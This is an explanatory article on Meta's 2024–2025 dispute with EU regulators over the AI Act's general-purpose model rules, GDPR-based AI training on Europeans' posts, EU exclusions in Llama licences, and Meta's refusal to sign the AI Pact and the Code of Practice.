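# Meta and EU AI regulation, 2024–2025: from taking part to refusing to sign

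## The EU rules at issue and Meta's part in making them

Meta Platforms, the American company behind Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, also develops Llama, a family of AI models whose trained parameters other developers can download. Its dispute with the European Union over AI ran from mid-2024, when the company was still negotiating with regulators, to July 2025, when it publicly refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice for such models. The dispute involves two laws. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets rules for AI models and the products that contain them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs what a company may do with personal data, including training a model on it. Different authorities enforce the two laws, and Meta had a long history with both.

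### General-purpose models under the AI Act

Most of the AI Act concerns AI systems, which are finished applications such as software that screens job applicants. A separate chapter covers the models that applications are built on. Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) explained this split to members of the European Parliament in *The European Union's AI code of practice*. A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model is one that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different products.

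That definition contains no number, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, supplied one in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model generally counts as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model with about a billion parameters typically needs that much computation when trained on a large dataset. The test is only indicative. For example, a model that meets both conditions but can only transcribe speech falls outside the definition.

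The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four duties for every GPAI provider. The provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and give it on request to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these companies. It must give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes detecting and respecting the notices rights-holders use to keep their works out of data mining. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office, though none of the other material has to be public.

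Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones. The law presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP of training compute, a hundred times the GPAI line, and the Commission can designate models below it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must evaluate these models, including with adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). They must also assess and reduce EU-wide risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the threshold or it becomes known that it will. When notifying, the provider can argue that the model is less capable than its compute implies, but if the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from when the model met the threshold.

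Llama crossed that line in July 2024. Calviño (2024), in *The EU AI Act migth prevent Meta from implementing their AI models*, quoted Meta's own technical documentation: a flagship model with 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens (fragments of words) of training text, and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The total is easy to check, because training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

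That is nearly four times the threshold, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, also counts the model as above it. Meta said the model used almost 50 times as much compute as the largest Llama 2, its 2023 model, which therefore used a little under 10^24. So when EU negotiators settled the Act in December 2023, the systemic-risk rules did not cover any model Meta had released. They did by the time the Act entered into force, and Meta then had more to lose from them.

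The GPAI rules took effect in stages:

- **1 August 2024:** the AI Act entered into force.
- **2 August 2025:** the duties of GPAI providers began to apply.
- **2 August 2026:** the Commission gained the power to enforce those duties, including through fines.
- **2 August 2027:** models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 must comply.

Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, belongs to the last group. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the "Digital Omnibus on AI", formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendment postponed rules for high-risk systems but left the enforcement date for GPAI models unchanged, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) confirms. It also gave the AI Office sole oversight of AI systems that a company builds on its own GPAI model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters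 into force* (2026). That would cover Meta's assistant, Meta AI, wherever it runs on a Meta model.

### The exemption for open models

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of these obligations. They need not produce the technical documentation or the information for businesses that build on the model, and those outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and provide the training summary. The European Commission reasons that releasing a model's parameters does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer dealt with copyright. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

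Meta probably gains very little from the open-source exemption, although it calls Llama "open source". Its largest Llama 3.1 model is over the compute threshold, and the smaller ones may not qualify because of their licence. Robison (2023), in *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, reported that Llama 2's terms required any company with 700 million or more monthly users to request a separate licence. Two years later, the Commission's guidelines gave "requiring additional licensing if monthly active users exceed a certain number" as an example of a restriction that disqualifies a licence, which describes Meta's clause almost exactly.

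The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source, had been pressing the same point. In *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, it objected that the Llama 3 licences restrict what people may use the models for. The Open Source Initiative (2025) also complained to the Commission that anyone who builds a highly successful system on Llama must negotiate special terms with Meta. It wrote that AI on such terms is "only free and open until a business wants to compete with them".

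Meta could still contest this reading, since the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. Unless a court rules otherwise, a Llama model under a licence with that clause is subject to all the ordinary GPAI duties.

### Personal data and the GDPR

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground for each use of personal data. The two that matter most for AI training are consent and legitimate interest. Consent, the more demanding of the two, requires the person to agree beforehand, freely and for a specific purpose, and lets them withdraw later. Legitimate interest does not require agreement, but the company has to identify a genuine interest, show that it needs the data to pursue it, and weigh that interest against the rights and reasonable expectations of the people concerned.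 If those outweigh the company's interest, it cannot rely on this ground. For sensitive data, such as information on health or political opinions, the GDPR adds further conditions that legitimate interest alone does not meet.

When a company uses people's data on the basis of legitimate interest, they have a right to object, and the "opt-out" forms in AI disputes are a way to exercise it. In practice, legitimate interest differs from consent in that the posts of users who do nothing go into the training data. Most users are in this group because they never open a privacy form. An objection is most useful before training starts, since a developer cannot easily remove one person's data from a trained model.

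A company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the privacy regulator of the country where it has its main establishment. Meta's European headquarters are in Dublin, so its lead regulator is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which asked Meta in June 2024 to delay training on Europeans' posts. In cross-border cases, the DPC must share its draft decisions with the other national authorities. If the authorities cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which all of them sit, settles the dispute by a binding vote.

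Before the AI dispute began, Meta had tried legitimate interest as its legal ground for personalised advertising in Europe and had to give it up. The DPC had been prepared to accept the company's contract with its users as the legal ground, but the board overruled it in December 2022. Meta switched to legitimate interest in the spring of 2023, and that November replaced it with a choice between consent and a paid subscription.

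### Meta in Brussels before June 2024

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, opposed parts of the EU's AI rules before a draft law existed. In 2020, when the Commission had published only a white paper, Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice-president for global affairs and communications, summarised the company's response in *Collaborating on the future of AI governance in the EU*. Clegg praised the EU as a leader in technology regulation and agreed that new rules should cover only the highest-risk uses. But he objected to the Commission's proposal that regulators or outside auditors check systems for those uses before a company could deploy them in the EU. Facebook wanted an arrangement modelled on the GDPR, in which companies would assess their own risks and regulators would step in when a company did this badly.

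The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Facebook was among those who commented before the consultation closed that August, according to *The fight to regulate high risk AI* (Conrad, 2021). According to a second-hand summary on cur.at, Facebook thought the draft defined high-risk systems too broadly and would lead to overregulation, which repeated the 2020 complaint. The summary attributes worries about general-purpose AI to Google, Microsoft, IBM and DeepMind, not to Facebook.

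General-purpose models became a central issue after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a version of the Act with duties for "foundation models", an earlier term for roughly the same models. Nine days later Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, met Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in California. Breton said afterwards that the two were "aligned" on AI regulation, and Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg, Altman Offer Support for EU Regulation of AI* (2023) reports that they agreed on a risk-based approach and on measures like watermarking. The Malay Mail (2023) reported that Clegg also spoke of a "constructive discussion".

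This is easy to overstate, because "aligned" was Breton's word and Facebook had already endorsed a risk-based approach in 2020 while opposing the enforcement system that came with it. The meeting also covered the EU's laws on online content and digital competition. The only firm result reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU, Meta Agree to July Stress Test on EU Online Content Rules* was Meta's agreement to let the EU test its readiness for the content rules.

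On 30 June, a week after the meeting, more than 150 executives and other signatories criticised the Parliament's draft. In their *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission* (2023), they warned that it would regulate foundation models heavily whatever their use, and that the costs and liability risks would drive companies and investors out of Europe. They accepted some obligations, including labels for AI-generated content and safety tests before release. They wanted a law of broad principles, with an expert regulator to work out the details in dialogue with business. The final Act partly followed this approach for GPAI models, since it states the duties briefly and a code of practice fills in the detail.

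Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was the only signatory who gave Meta as an affiliation. His entry reads "Meta, NYU", though Shin (2023), in *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a ‘critical productivity gap’*, identified him only by his Meta title. His signature is not quite enough to conclude that Meta itself signed. Many of the other signatories were chief executives, who can speak for a company in a way that a chief scientist with a second job at a university cannot, and Meta did not immediately respond when reporters asked for comment, according to the Lincoln Daily News. Still, one of Meta's most senior people publicly opposed the draft under the company's name, seven days after Breton had announced agreement.

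The letter contains nothing about open models, which Meta promoted separately. In December 2023, Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and universities that campaigns for open AI development. That same week, EU negotiators reached a deal on the Act that included an exemption for open models. It is hard to say how much Meta contributed to that exemption. GitHub, Hugging Face and Creative Commons, which unlike Meta had no user-number clause to defend, had also asked for lighter rules on open-source AI.

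Meta's AI record before June 2024 shows little cooperation, if cooperation means doing something a regulator has asked for. The content test qualifies, but it was not about AI. In 2020 Facebook offered to run joint trials of new AI rules with European policymakers, like those it was then running with a regulator in Singapore. The rest of its engagement with Brussels on AI was lobbying, through submissions, meetings and public advocacy. This was mostly courteous and mostly in favour of lighter rules, and it included opposition from the start.

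### From Clegg to Kaplan

Clegg, the public face of that approach, had worked at the European Commission and served five years in the European Parliament, according to IAPP's *Nick Clegg*. He was Britain's deputy prime minister from 2010 to 2015, joined Facebook in 2018 and took charge of all its policy work in 2022. The author biography on Penguin Random House's *Nick Clegg* page credits him with having moved Meta "toward engagement with regulation", though a publisher has an interest in promoting its author. Even so, Clegg was speaking out against strict EU rules on AI in the months before he left, according to Kroet (2025), in *Nick Clegg to step down as Meta's global affairs chief*.

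Clegg announced his departure on 2 January 2025, in a post that LBC's *Clegg leaves Meta role as Republican promoted ahead of Trump presidency* (2025) reproduces. His deputy, Joel Kaplan, a Republican who had been at the company since 2011, succeeded him. Kaplan had been deputy chief of staff for policy to President George W. Bush from 2006 to 2009, as eNCA's *Nick Clegg leaves Meta global policy team* notes. Donald Trump's second inauguration was less than three weeks away, and Kroet read the promotion as a possible attempt to get closer to the new administration. Clegg wrote that he would spend the next few months handing over to Kaplan.

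## The 2024 dispute over training data and withheld Llama models

Clegg still ran Meta's policy work when a dispute arose over the company's plan to train Llama on Europeans' posts. The dispute fell under the GDPR, not the AI Act, and led Meta to withhold some of its models from the EU.

### The training plan and the pause

In March 2024 Meta told the Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it intended to train its language model on public content that adults in the EU had shared on Facebook and Instagram. Accounts of the regulator's reaction differ. According to its *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), the DPC found several problems with the plan and raised them with Meta. According to Axios' *Scoop*, Meta maintained that it had received only minimal feedback and had dealt with it. Heise's *Meta cancels AI training with data under GDPR for the time being* reports that the DPC at first wanted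 to approve the project and reconsidered after protests.

From 22 May Meta sent Europeans more than two billion notifications and emails about a new privacy policy due to take effect on 26 June, with a link to a form for objecting. Norway's data protection authority wrote on 4 June that the plan's legality was "doubtful". Two days later noyb, an Austrian privacy group founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, complained to the data protection authorities of ten EU countries and Norway (noyb, 2024). It asked them to use the GDPR's urgency procedure, which lets a national authority temporarily halt a company's use of data and can lead to an EU-wide decision by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB).

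Meta defended the plan on 10 June in *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* (Fratta, 2024), then paused it four days later. The Data Protection Commission (DPC) welcomed "the decision by Meta" in *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024). In an update to Fratta's post, Meta said it was disappointed by a "request" that the DPC had made on behalf of all the European authorities. Axios wrote that Meta "was ordered" to stop, but neither Meta nor the DPC mentioned an order. Because Meta could have refused and left the DPC to open a formal case, the pause is the clearest example of cooperation in its AI record up to then, even if the threat of urgency procedures in eleven countries left it little choice.

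Meta also said it could not launch its Meta AI assistant in Europe for now, because without local data it could offer only "a second-rate experience". The same day, noyb replied that Meta could offer its AI in Europe if it asked users for valid consent, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Meta’s AI Arriving in Europe*.

### Consent or opt-out

Fratta based the case for legitimate interest on the plan's limits. Meta would use only posts, comments, photos and captions that adults had made public, and no private messages with friends and family. Fratta argued that models learn patterns, such as colloquial phrases, and are not a database of individuals. Anyone who submitted the form before training began would keep their data out of that round and all later ones, and the form was three clicks away. Fratta added that Google and OpenAI had already trained on Europeans' data, with less openness. Their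 conduct does not make Meta's training lawful, though the complaint about unequal treatment may be fair.

noyb argued that the law required consent. The EU's Court of Justice had already rejected Meta's claim to a legitimate interest in using people's data for advertising, and noyb considered AI training a broader and more aggressive use. It objected that some 400 million people would have to act to protect themselves, through a form that required a login and personal reasons. It also pointed to Meta's earlier statements that it could not separate EU users' data from other users', or sensitive data such as political opinions from the rest. If that was true, Meta could hardly keep out the sensitive data that legitimate interest alone does not cover.

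The two sides were partly describing different plans. noyb read the new privacy policy as letting Meta use all public and non-public data since 2007 for any kind of "AI technology". Four days later, Fratta described a much narrower plan. The legal scholar Pesch (2025), in *AI hot mess*, treats Fratta's post as a limit that Meta set after the complaints.

The advertising judgment does not settle whether the narrower plan was lawful. People who publish a post expect strangers to read it, whereas few expect a company to build an advertising profile from their behaviour. It is harder to say whether they also expected Meta to train a model on the post years later. The authorities had not decided the point in June 2024. Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI), who supervises Meta's German office, wrote in *AI training with personal data on Instagram and Facebook* (2024) that the question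 of the legal basis "remains open", and advised worried users to object at once.

### Multimodal models withheld from the EU

A couple of weeks after the pause, European privacy regulators sent Meta dozens of questions. On 17 July the company told Axios that it would release a multimodal Llama model, which can work with images, audio and video as well as text, "over the coming months, but not in the EU". It blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Axios reported that Meta's difficulty was with training on European data under the GDPR, not with the AI Act.

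Meta still released the text-only Llama 3.1 in the EU that month, without explaining why it treated the two kinds of model differently. The training pause applied to language models too, so it does not explain the difference. Photographs might, because Meta had planned to train on public photos, and a model that interprets images could carry more legal risk if its training data included recognisable Europeans. *Meta Withholds Models From Europe*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, attributed the decision to fear of penalties under privacy law. Meta may also have been bargaining. The text-only release kept European developers using Llama, while the missing models gave them a reason to complain to regulators. Meta's statements fit either explanation, and ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* noted that the company did not specify its concerns.

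Meta planned to release the same multimodal model in the United Kingdom, which has kept an almost identical copy of the GDPR, so the text of the law was not the obstacle in the EU. A lack of local training data was not the obstacle either, since Meta had also paused training on British posts in June and was still waiting to restart when it announced the British release. That leaves the conduct of EU regulators, which is the explanation Meta had given all along. It told Axios that EU regulators took much longer to interpret existing law and that it did not see the same uncertainty in the UK.

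Later events in Britain only partly support this. Meta resumed its plans there in September, after promising the regulator an easier opt-out. But *Mark Zuckerberg says Europe needs more consistent AI regulation* (Meyer, 2024) reported that the regulator had not fully approved the training and was still monitoring it. Meta was evidently willing to proceed without legal certainty where no regulator stopped it.

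Meyer pointed out that X and LinkedIn continued to offer AI in Europe, even though X had stopped training on Europeans' personal data and LinkedIn was not attempting it. Meta answered that deployment was not worthwhile if its models could not learn European idioms and culture. That answer is hard to reconcile with Meta's release of Llama 3.1 in the EU.

### The Zuckerberg–Ek article

Zuckerberg put the complaint in more general terms in August, together with Daniel Ek, the chief executive of the Swedish music-streaming company Spotify. The Economist published their article on 21 August, and it appeared on the companies' own sites two days later. Zuckerberg and Ek (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg and Daniel Ek on Why Europe Should Embrace Open-Source AI*, reasoned roughly as follows:

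1. Open-source AI suits Europe. Developers can build on it cheaply, institutions keep more control over their data, and a few large companies do not end up with all the power. Europe also has more open-source developers than America.
2. Europe's rules are fragmented. The GDPR was supposed to harmonise the use of data, but national regulators cannot agree on how to apply it. Meta had to delay its training for that reason, and not because it had broken any law.
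3. Regulators should act against known harms, but "pre-emptive regulation of theoretical harms" stifles new technologies such as open-source AI.
4. Europe will therefore miss out on models such as the multimodal Llama unless it adopts clearer policies and enforces them more consistently.

The case for open models applies to open models in general, and Llama is a doubtful example because of its licence restrictions, which the Open Source Initiative had criticised. Europe also had an open-model developer, the French company Mistral. In *Spotify & Meta Love Open Source AI and the DMA, Wait*, Siegler (2024) thought Ek should have called Mistral instead of Meta.

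Zuckerberg and Ek had a stronger argument about fragmentation, but they overstated Meta's innocence. The authorities had not found a violation because they had not yet decided whether the plan was lawful.

The argument about theoretical harms does not fit their example, in which regulators were applying the GDPR's ordinary rules on personal data to a new use of that data. It would fit the AI Act better, but the article never names that law. The harms are also not entirely theoretical. Pesch cites studies in which researchers extracted training data, some of it personal contact information, from language models, including Llama models. Pesch also says that knowledge of how models memorise such data is still limited, so the size of the risk is unclear.

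Siegler's main objection concerned Ek, because Spotify had championed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, in its long fight with Apple. The DMA sets duties in advance, the approach the article opposed for AI, and Siegler summed up the position as "regulation for thee, but not for me". One could reply that the harm from Apple's conduct was known, while any harm from open-source AI was not. Siegler answered that the EU would say it should have regulated Apple before the harm was known. The DMA also binds Meta, so the two authors are unlikely to have agreed about it, and the article leaves it out. Spotify also had a commercial interest in AI. The article says early investment in AI made the company what it is, and sees "tremendous potential" for open-source AI in streaming.

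None of this refutes the argument, much of which Siegler agreed with, but it does make Ek less useful to Meta as an independent European voice.

### The open letter of 19 September

Meta gathered a much larger group for its next appeal, *Europe needs regulatory certainty on AI*, a letter that came out on 19 September and ran as an advertisement in the Financial Times. Its signatories called themselves "a group of companies, researchers and institutions integral to Europe". They did not name an organiser, but Ericsson's *Open Letter* announcement describes the letter as "coordinated by Meta".

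The letter carries 49 names, including several academics and two people from Meta, Zuckerberg and LeCun. Press counts vary, and MediaPost's *Criteo, Ericsson, Meta, Others Sign Open Letter To EU On AI Regulation* counted 59 companies besides Meta. The heads of SAP, Ericsson, Klarna and thyssenkrupp signed, as did the chairman of EssilorLuxottica, which makes the Ray-Ban glasses in which Meta planned to use its multimodal models. When Meyer asked Ericsson what problems AI regulation was causing it, the company declined to comment and pointed to a post by its chief executive about Europe lagging behind.

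The signatories asked privacy regulators for "harmonised, consistent, quick and clear decisions" and "a modern interpretation of GDPR provisions". They were asking for more than certainty, because they also wanted the decisions to "enable European data to be used in AI training". If every authority in Europe had promptly ruled that Meta needed consent, the decision would have been harmonised, quick and clear, but Meta would have been worse off.

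Schrems agreed with part of the complaint. "They are absolutely right that there are conflicting views," he told Meyer, adding that some of the authorities' guidelines showed no grasp of how language models work. But noyb wanted the authorities to agree on consent, while Meta wanted an opt-out.

Nils Rauer, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Let data be used to train AI, EU urged*, stressed that the letter was "not meant to challenge the newly enacted EU AI Act". The letter's specific complaints support this, since they are all about data protection. Meta therefore took a separate step five days later when it refused to join the AI Pact, which did concern the AI Act.

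### The board's opinion and the 2025 restart

The DPC was already seeking a common European position. In the same month as the letter, it asked the EDPB for a formal opinion on personal data in AI models, which the board adopted on 17 December 2024. The EDPB confirmed that a developer can rely on legitimate interest if it meets the usual tests of necessity and balance. It said authorities should judge what people could reasonably expect by considering factors such as whether the data was public and whether people knew it was online. If people's interests outweigh the company's, safeguards such as easier ways to object may limit the harm. The board also warned that training a model unlawfully could make it unlawful to deploy.

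This weakened noyb's position that the law required consent, but it did not approve Meta's plan, because the board left national authorities to decide each case. In *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues wrote that companies welcomed the confirmation but had hoped for more practical solutions.

Meta then revised its plan, and the DPC obtained several changes:

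- clearer notices to users, and more time to act on them;
- a simpler objection form that worked inside the apps and across Europe;
- information on how to switch all past posts from public to private;
- better measures to remove identifying details from the data and to filter what the model produces;
- updated risk assessments, including the one that justified legitimate interest.

Meta kept its legal basis and its opt-out. The DPC required it to report by October 2025 on how well the safeguards worked. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), published in April, announced that the training data would now also include people's questions to Meta AI, which Fratta had mentioned in 2024 only as a future possibility.

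By then the assistant was already available in Europe. Meta had launched its chat function in six European languages in March 2025, two months before it trained on any of the disputed posts, even though it had said in June 2024 that it could not launch without local data. Meta's *Europe, Meet Your Newest Assistant* (2025) presented the launch as a first step towards the American version.

Opponents tried to stop the restart, which Meta had set for 27 May. The Norwegian Consumer Council complained in a letter (Forbrukerrådet, 2025) that Meta had not shown why it needed the data. A consumer association in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction, citing both the GDPR and the DMA. The court refused on 23 May. According to a summary on Mondaq, the judges noted that Meta had announced the plan in 2024 and had told users of their right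 to object. They found that Meta's interest prevailed even though the posts might include sensitive data and data about minors. heise's *Cologne ruling* reports that Germany's federal data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, called the decision "unbelievable".

The ruling is a weak precedent because the court made it in summary proceedings and it does not bind other courts. Pesch criticises the judges for relying on informal statements from a Meta manager and on a short statement from the DPC. The DPC issued that statement the night before the hearing and cited no specific provision of the GDPR in it. Pesch's account of the hearing comes from two people who attended, one of them on the consumer association's side.

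Hamburg's commissioner had meanwhile moved to block the training in Germany for at least three months, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). The commissioner dropped this on 27 May to keep the European position consistent, and Meta began training the same day, after the dispute had delayed it by eleven months. In August another German court dismissed a Dutch foundation's application as not urgent enough, without deciding whether the training was lawful.

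### The EU exclusion in the Llama licences

The restart did not bring the withheld models to European developers. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), dated 25 September 2024, grants a "worldwide" licence but makes it subject to a use policy. That policy, which Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B* page reproduces, takes the rights to multimodal models away from anyone domiciled in the EU and any company with its principal place of business there. People who merely use a product containing such a model are not affected. Meta repeated the clause for Llama 4 in April 2025. It even put the clause in the policy for Llama 3.3, whose 70-billion-parameter model handles only text, as Meta's team confirmed to a developer posting as ptrdvn, in *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*

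Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* allows a company based outside the EU to sell products with these models in Europe, and even to have developers in its EU office work on them. Axios had expected a broader restriction that might also prevent such sales. European companies may not build these products, although Zuckerberg and Ek had promised in their article that open-source AI would create "a level playing field".

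The clause does not match the territory of the GDPR either. The GDPR also applies in Norway, which belongs to the European Economic Area but not to the EU, and whose regulator had publicly doubted Meta's plan, yet Norwegian companies may use the models. Meta's lawyers considered the wider area elsewhere in the licence, naming Meta's Irish subsidiary as the contracting party for licensees in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. The clause does little to protect Europeans' data, because it leaves out Norway and lets the models reach EU users through foreign products. More plausibly, it was meant to reduce Meta's own legal exposure in the EU, to put pressure on regulators, or both, though the mismatch with the GDPR's territory could be loose drafting.

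Meta kept the clause when training resumed, and its FAQ still listed the restriction in August 2026. That month, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a new model that handles images and video as well as text. However, Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta released this model under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that does not exclude users in the EU.

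## The two voluntary agreements Meta declined: the AI Pact and the Code of Practice

### The AI Pact

The AI Pact let companies start on the AI Act's requirements before the law obliged them to. The European Commission's *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (2024) lists three promises that all signatories made: to adopt a strategy for using AI and preparing to comply with the Act, to identify which of their AI systems the Act would probably treat as high-risk, and to teach their staff about AI. More than half of the first signatories made further promises, such as human oversight of their systems or labels on deepfakes. The pledges were not legally binding, and they concerned finished applications more than models like Llama.

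The Commission announced the first 115 signatories of the AI Pact on 25 September 2024. They included Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, but not Meta (Stieffatre, *Meta notably absent among EU AI Pact signatories*). Meta had explained the day before that it was "focusing on our compliance work under the AI Act at this time" and might join later, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Spurns EU’s Voluntary AI Safety Pledge Ahead of New Law*. *Apple and Meta snub AI safety pact* (Cuthbertson, 2024) quoted a longer version of the statement, in which Meta also welcomed "harmonised EU rules" and warned that the EU could miss a "once-in-a-generation opportunity".

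The reason is weak, because the core pledges were themselves largely compliance work. A company already preparing for the Act would have had little more to do, apart from the public progress report that the Commission invited signatories to publish after a year. Bloomberg suggested that Llama's openness was another obstacle, because Meta would find it hard to map the risks of what people build with the model. That would also explain why Mistral, another developer of open models, declined. But the Commission addressed the pledges to companies that provide or deploy AI systems, and IBM, which also releases open models, signed them.

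Apple, Anthropic and TikTok also stayed out of the AI Pact, so Meta's absence is weak evidence of hostility to the AI Act. Bloomberg noted that companies would face no consequences for not signing. Meta could have joined later but had not done so by July 2026, when the European Commission listed more than 230 signatories. Apple and Mistral were also missing from the list.

### The drafting of the Code

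The Code of Practice mattered more to Meta, because it deals with the duties that bind the company as the provider of Llama. Independent experts wrote the Code in a process open to companies and other interested groups. There were 13 experts, according to Hello Partner's *Meta Refuses to Sign EU AI Code of Practice in Shocking Statement* (2025). They started in September 2024 and missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025, as the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), noted. The Code came out on 10 July, just over three weeks before the duties began to apply.

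Meta's most visible contribution to the drafting was a public warning from Joel Kaplan on 4 February 2025, at an event Meta hosted in Brussels. Kaplan said the Code went beyond the AI Act in ways that were "frankly, unworkable". Kroet (2025), in *Meta top official warns penalising US companies will not make EU competitive*, quotes him as adding that "as it stands today, Meta wouldn't sign up to the current draft". He also complained of "unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source AI models", according to Stieffatre (2025), in *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is “infeasible”*. A month earlier, eight industry associations had also told the Commission that the draft added requirements the Act did not provide for.

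Kaplan was objecting to a draft, and another was due later that month, so his warning may have been as much a bargaining move as a decision. Meta could still sign a version it liked better.

### What the Code contains

The final Code has three chapters, which different experts wrote and companies can sign separately. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the transparency chapter as a form on which providers record the information that Article 53 of the Act already requires.

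The copyright chapter sets out how to meet the Article 53 duty to have a copyright policy. According to Hello Partner, signatories must keep pirated works out of their training data and respect rights-holders' requests to exclude their content.

The safety and security chapter is much the most demanding, but it concerns only the few companies whose models carry systemic risk. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59*, from an American non-profit, summarises the procedure. Before a major decision such as a release, a company must:

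1. identify the systemic risks, with special attention to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, offensive hacking and harmful manipulation;
2. analyse each risk, for example by testing the model, and in some cases bring in outside evaluators if the model is riskier than those already on the EU market;
3. decide whether the risks are acceptable, and reduce them before going ahead if they are not.

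After release, the company must keep monitoring the model and send a first report on a serious incident within days. It may use different methods if it can show that they are at least as safe.

### Kaplan's objections to the final version

Kaplan announced Meta's decision in a LinkedIn post on 18 July 2025 that began, "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI." TheFly's *Meta Platforms won't sign EU's AI code, Kaplan says* has the fullest text of the post. Kaplan claimed that the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers", that its measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", and that it would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe" and hold back European companies that build on them. He did not name any measures, so anyone testing these claims has to work out which ones Meta may have meant.

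Legal uncertainty is the weakest of the complaints, though it had some basis when Meta declined to sign. The Commission's AI Office and the member states still had to approve the Code, as *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* reports, so a company could not yet be sure that signing would help it. They have since confirmed that providers can use the Code to demonstrate compliance. The remaining uncertainty comes mostly from the Act. Article 55 requires a provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not explain how, so a company that refuses the Code has to guess what the AI Office will accept.

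Kaplan had a stronger case when he argued that the Code goes beyond the Act, and other companies agreed at least in part. According to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), Google complained about slow approvals, having to disclose trade secrets, and requirements that went further than EU copyright law. Elon Musk's xAI called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach".

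Whether they are right depends on the measure. Article 53 already requires developers to respect rights-holders' opt-outs. It does not include the ban on pirated works, but the ban fits its copyright duty, since the EU's exception for data mining covers only works that the developer can lawfully access. In the safety chapter, the reporting deadlines turn the Act's phrase "without undue delay" into specific time limits. The requirement for outside evaluators looks more like an addition, since Article 55 does not mention them. It adds a burden, but "far beyond" seems a stretch because it applies only in some cases.

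The Commission answers that the Code is voluntary and companies may comply in another way. Its finding that the Code is "adequate" does not settle whether the Code goes beyond the law, since a code can be enough to satisfy the law and still contain more than the law requires. Meta could reply that the Code is less voluntary than it looks. The Commission suggests that companies that haven't signed do a "gap analysis" comparing their own measures with the Code's. If the AI Office judges every company against the Code, anything in it that goes beyond the law will in effect apply to those companies too.

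Kaplan's prediction of harm has not held up well so far. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the Code and have since published training-data summaries for new models, which the Act requires only for models on the EU market. Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 and put it on the EU market the same day. The Code and the Act may still have added costs or delayed other products, but they did not stop these companies from bringing advanced models to Europe. The Code's safety chapter places no duties on European companies that build on other firms' models, and its transparency chapter should get them better information about the models they use.

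### The "Stop the Clock" letter

Kaplan also cited a letter from European businesses asking the Commission to "Stop the Clock". In TheFly's version of his post, 44 of Europe's largest companies had signed it, "including Bosch, Siemens, SAP, Airbus and BNP". The text in LatestLY's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI code of practice* has "over 40" companies and no names, so Kaplan may have edited the post.

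An edit would make sense, because only two of the five companies, Airbus and BNP Paribas, are on the list of signatories published by the letter's organiser, the EU AI Champions Initiative. Bosch, SAP and Siemens are not, though Siemens Energy, a separate company, did sign. The letter had 46 signatories when SpaceDaily published a report on it on 3 July 2025. The list now has 58 names, including Mercedes-Benz, Lufthansa, ASML, start-ups and trade associations.

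The letter does support Kaplan's general complaint. Its signatories wrote that "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations" were endangering Europe's AI ambitions. They asked the Commission to delay the Act's main duties, including those for general-purpose models, by two years and to simplify the rules in the meantime.

But the companies could not have been objecting to the contents of the final Code, because they wrote before it came out. They mentioned it only to complain that the "much anticipated" document was late. They wanted to delay the Act, not reject it, and said they were committed to "trustworthy, human-centric AI". At least two of them, Mistral and the German image-model developer Black Forest Labs, went on to sign the Code, so wanting a delay did not rule out signing.

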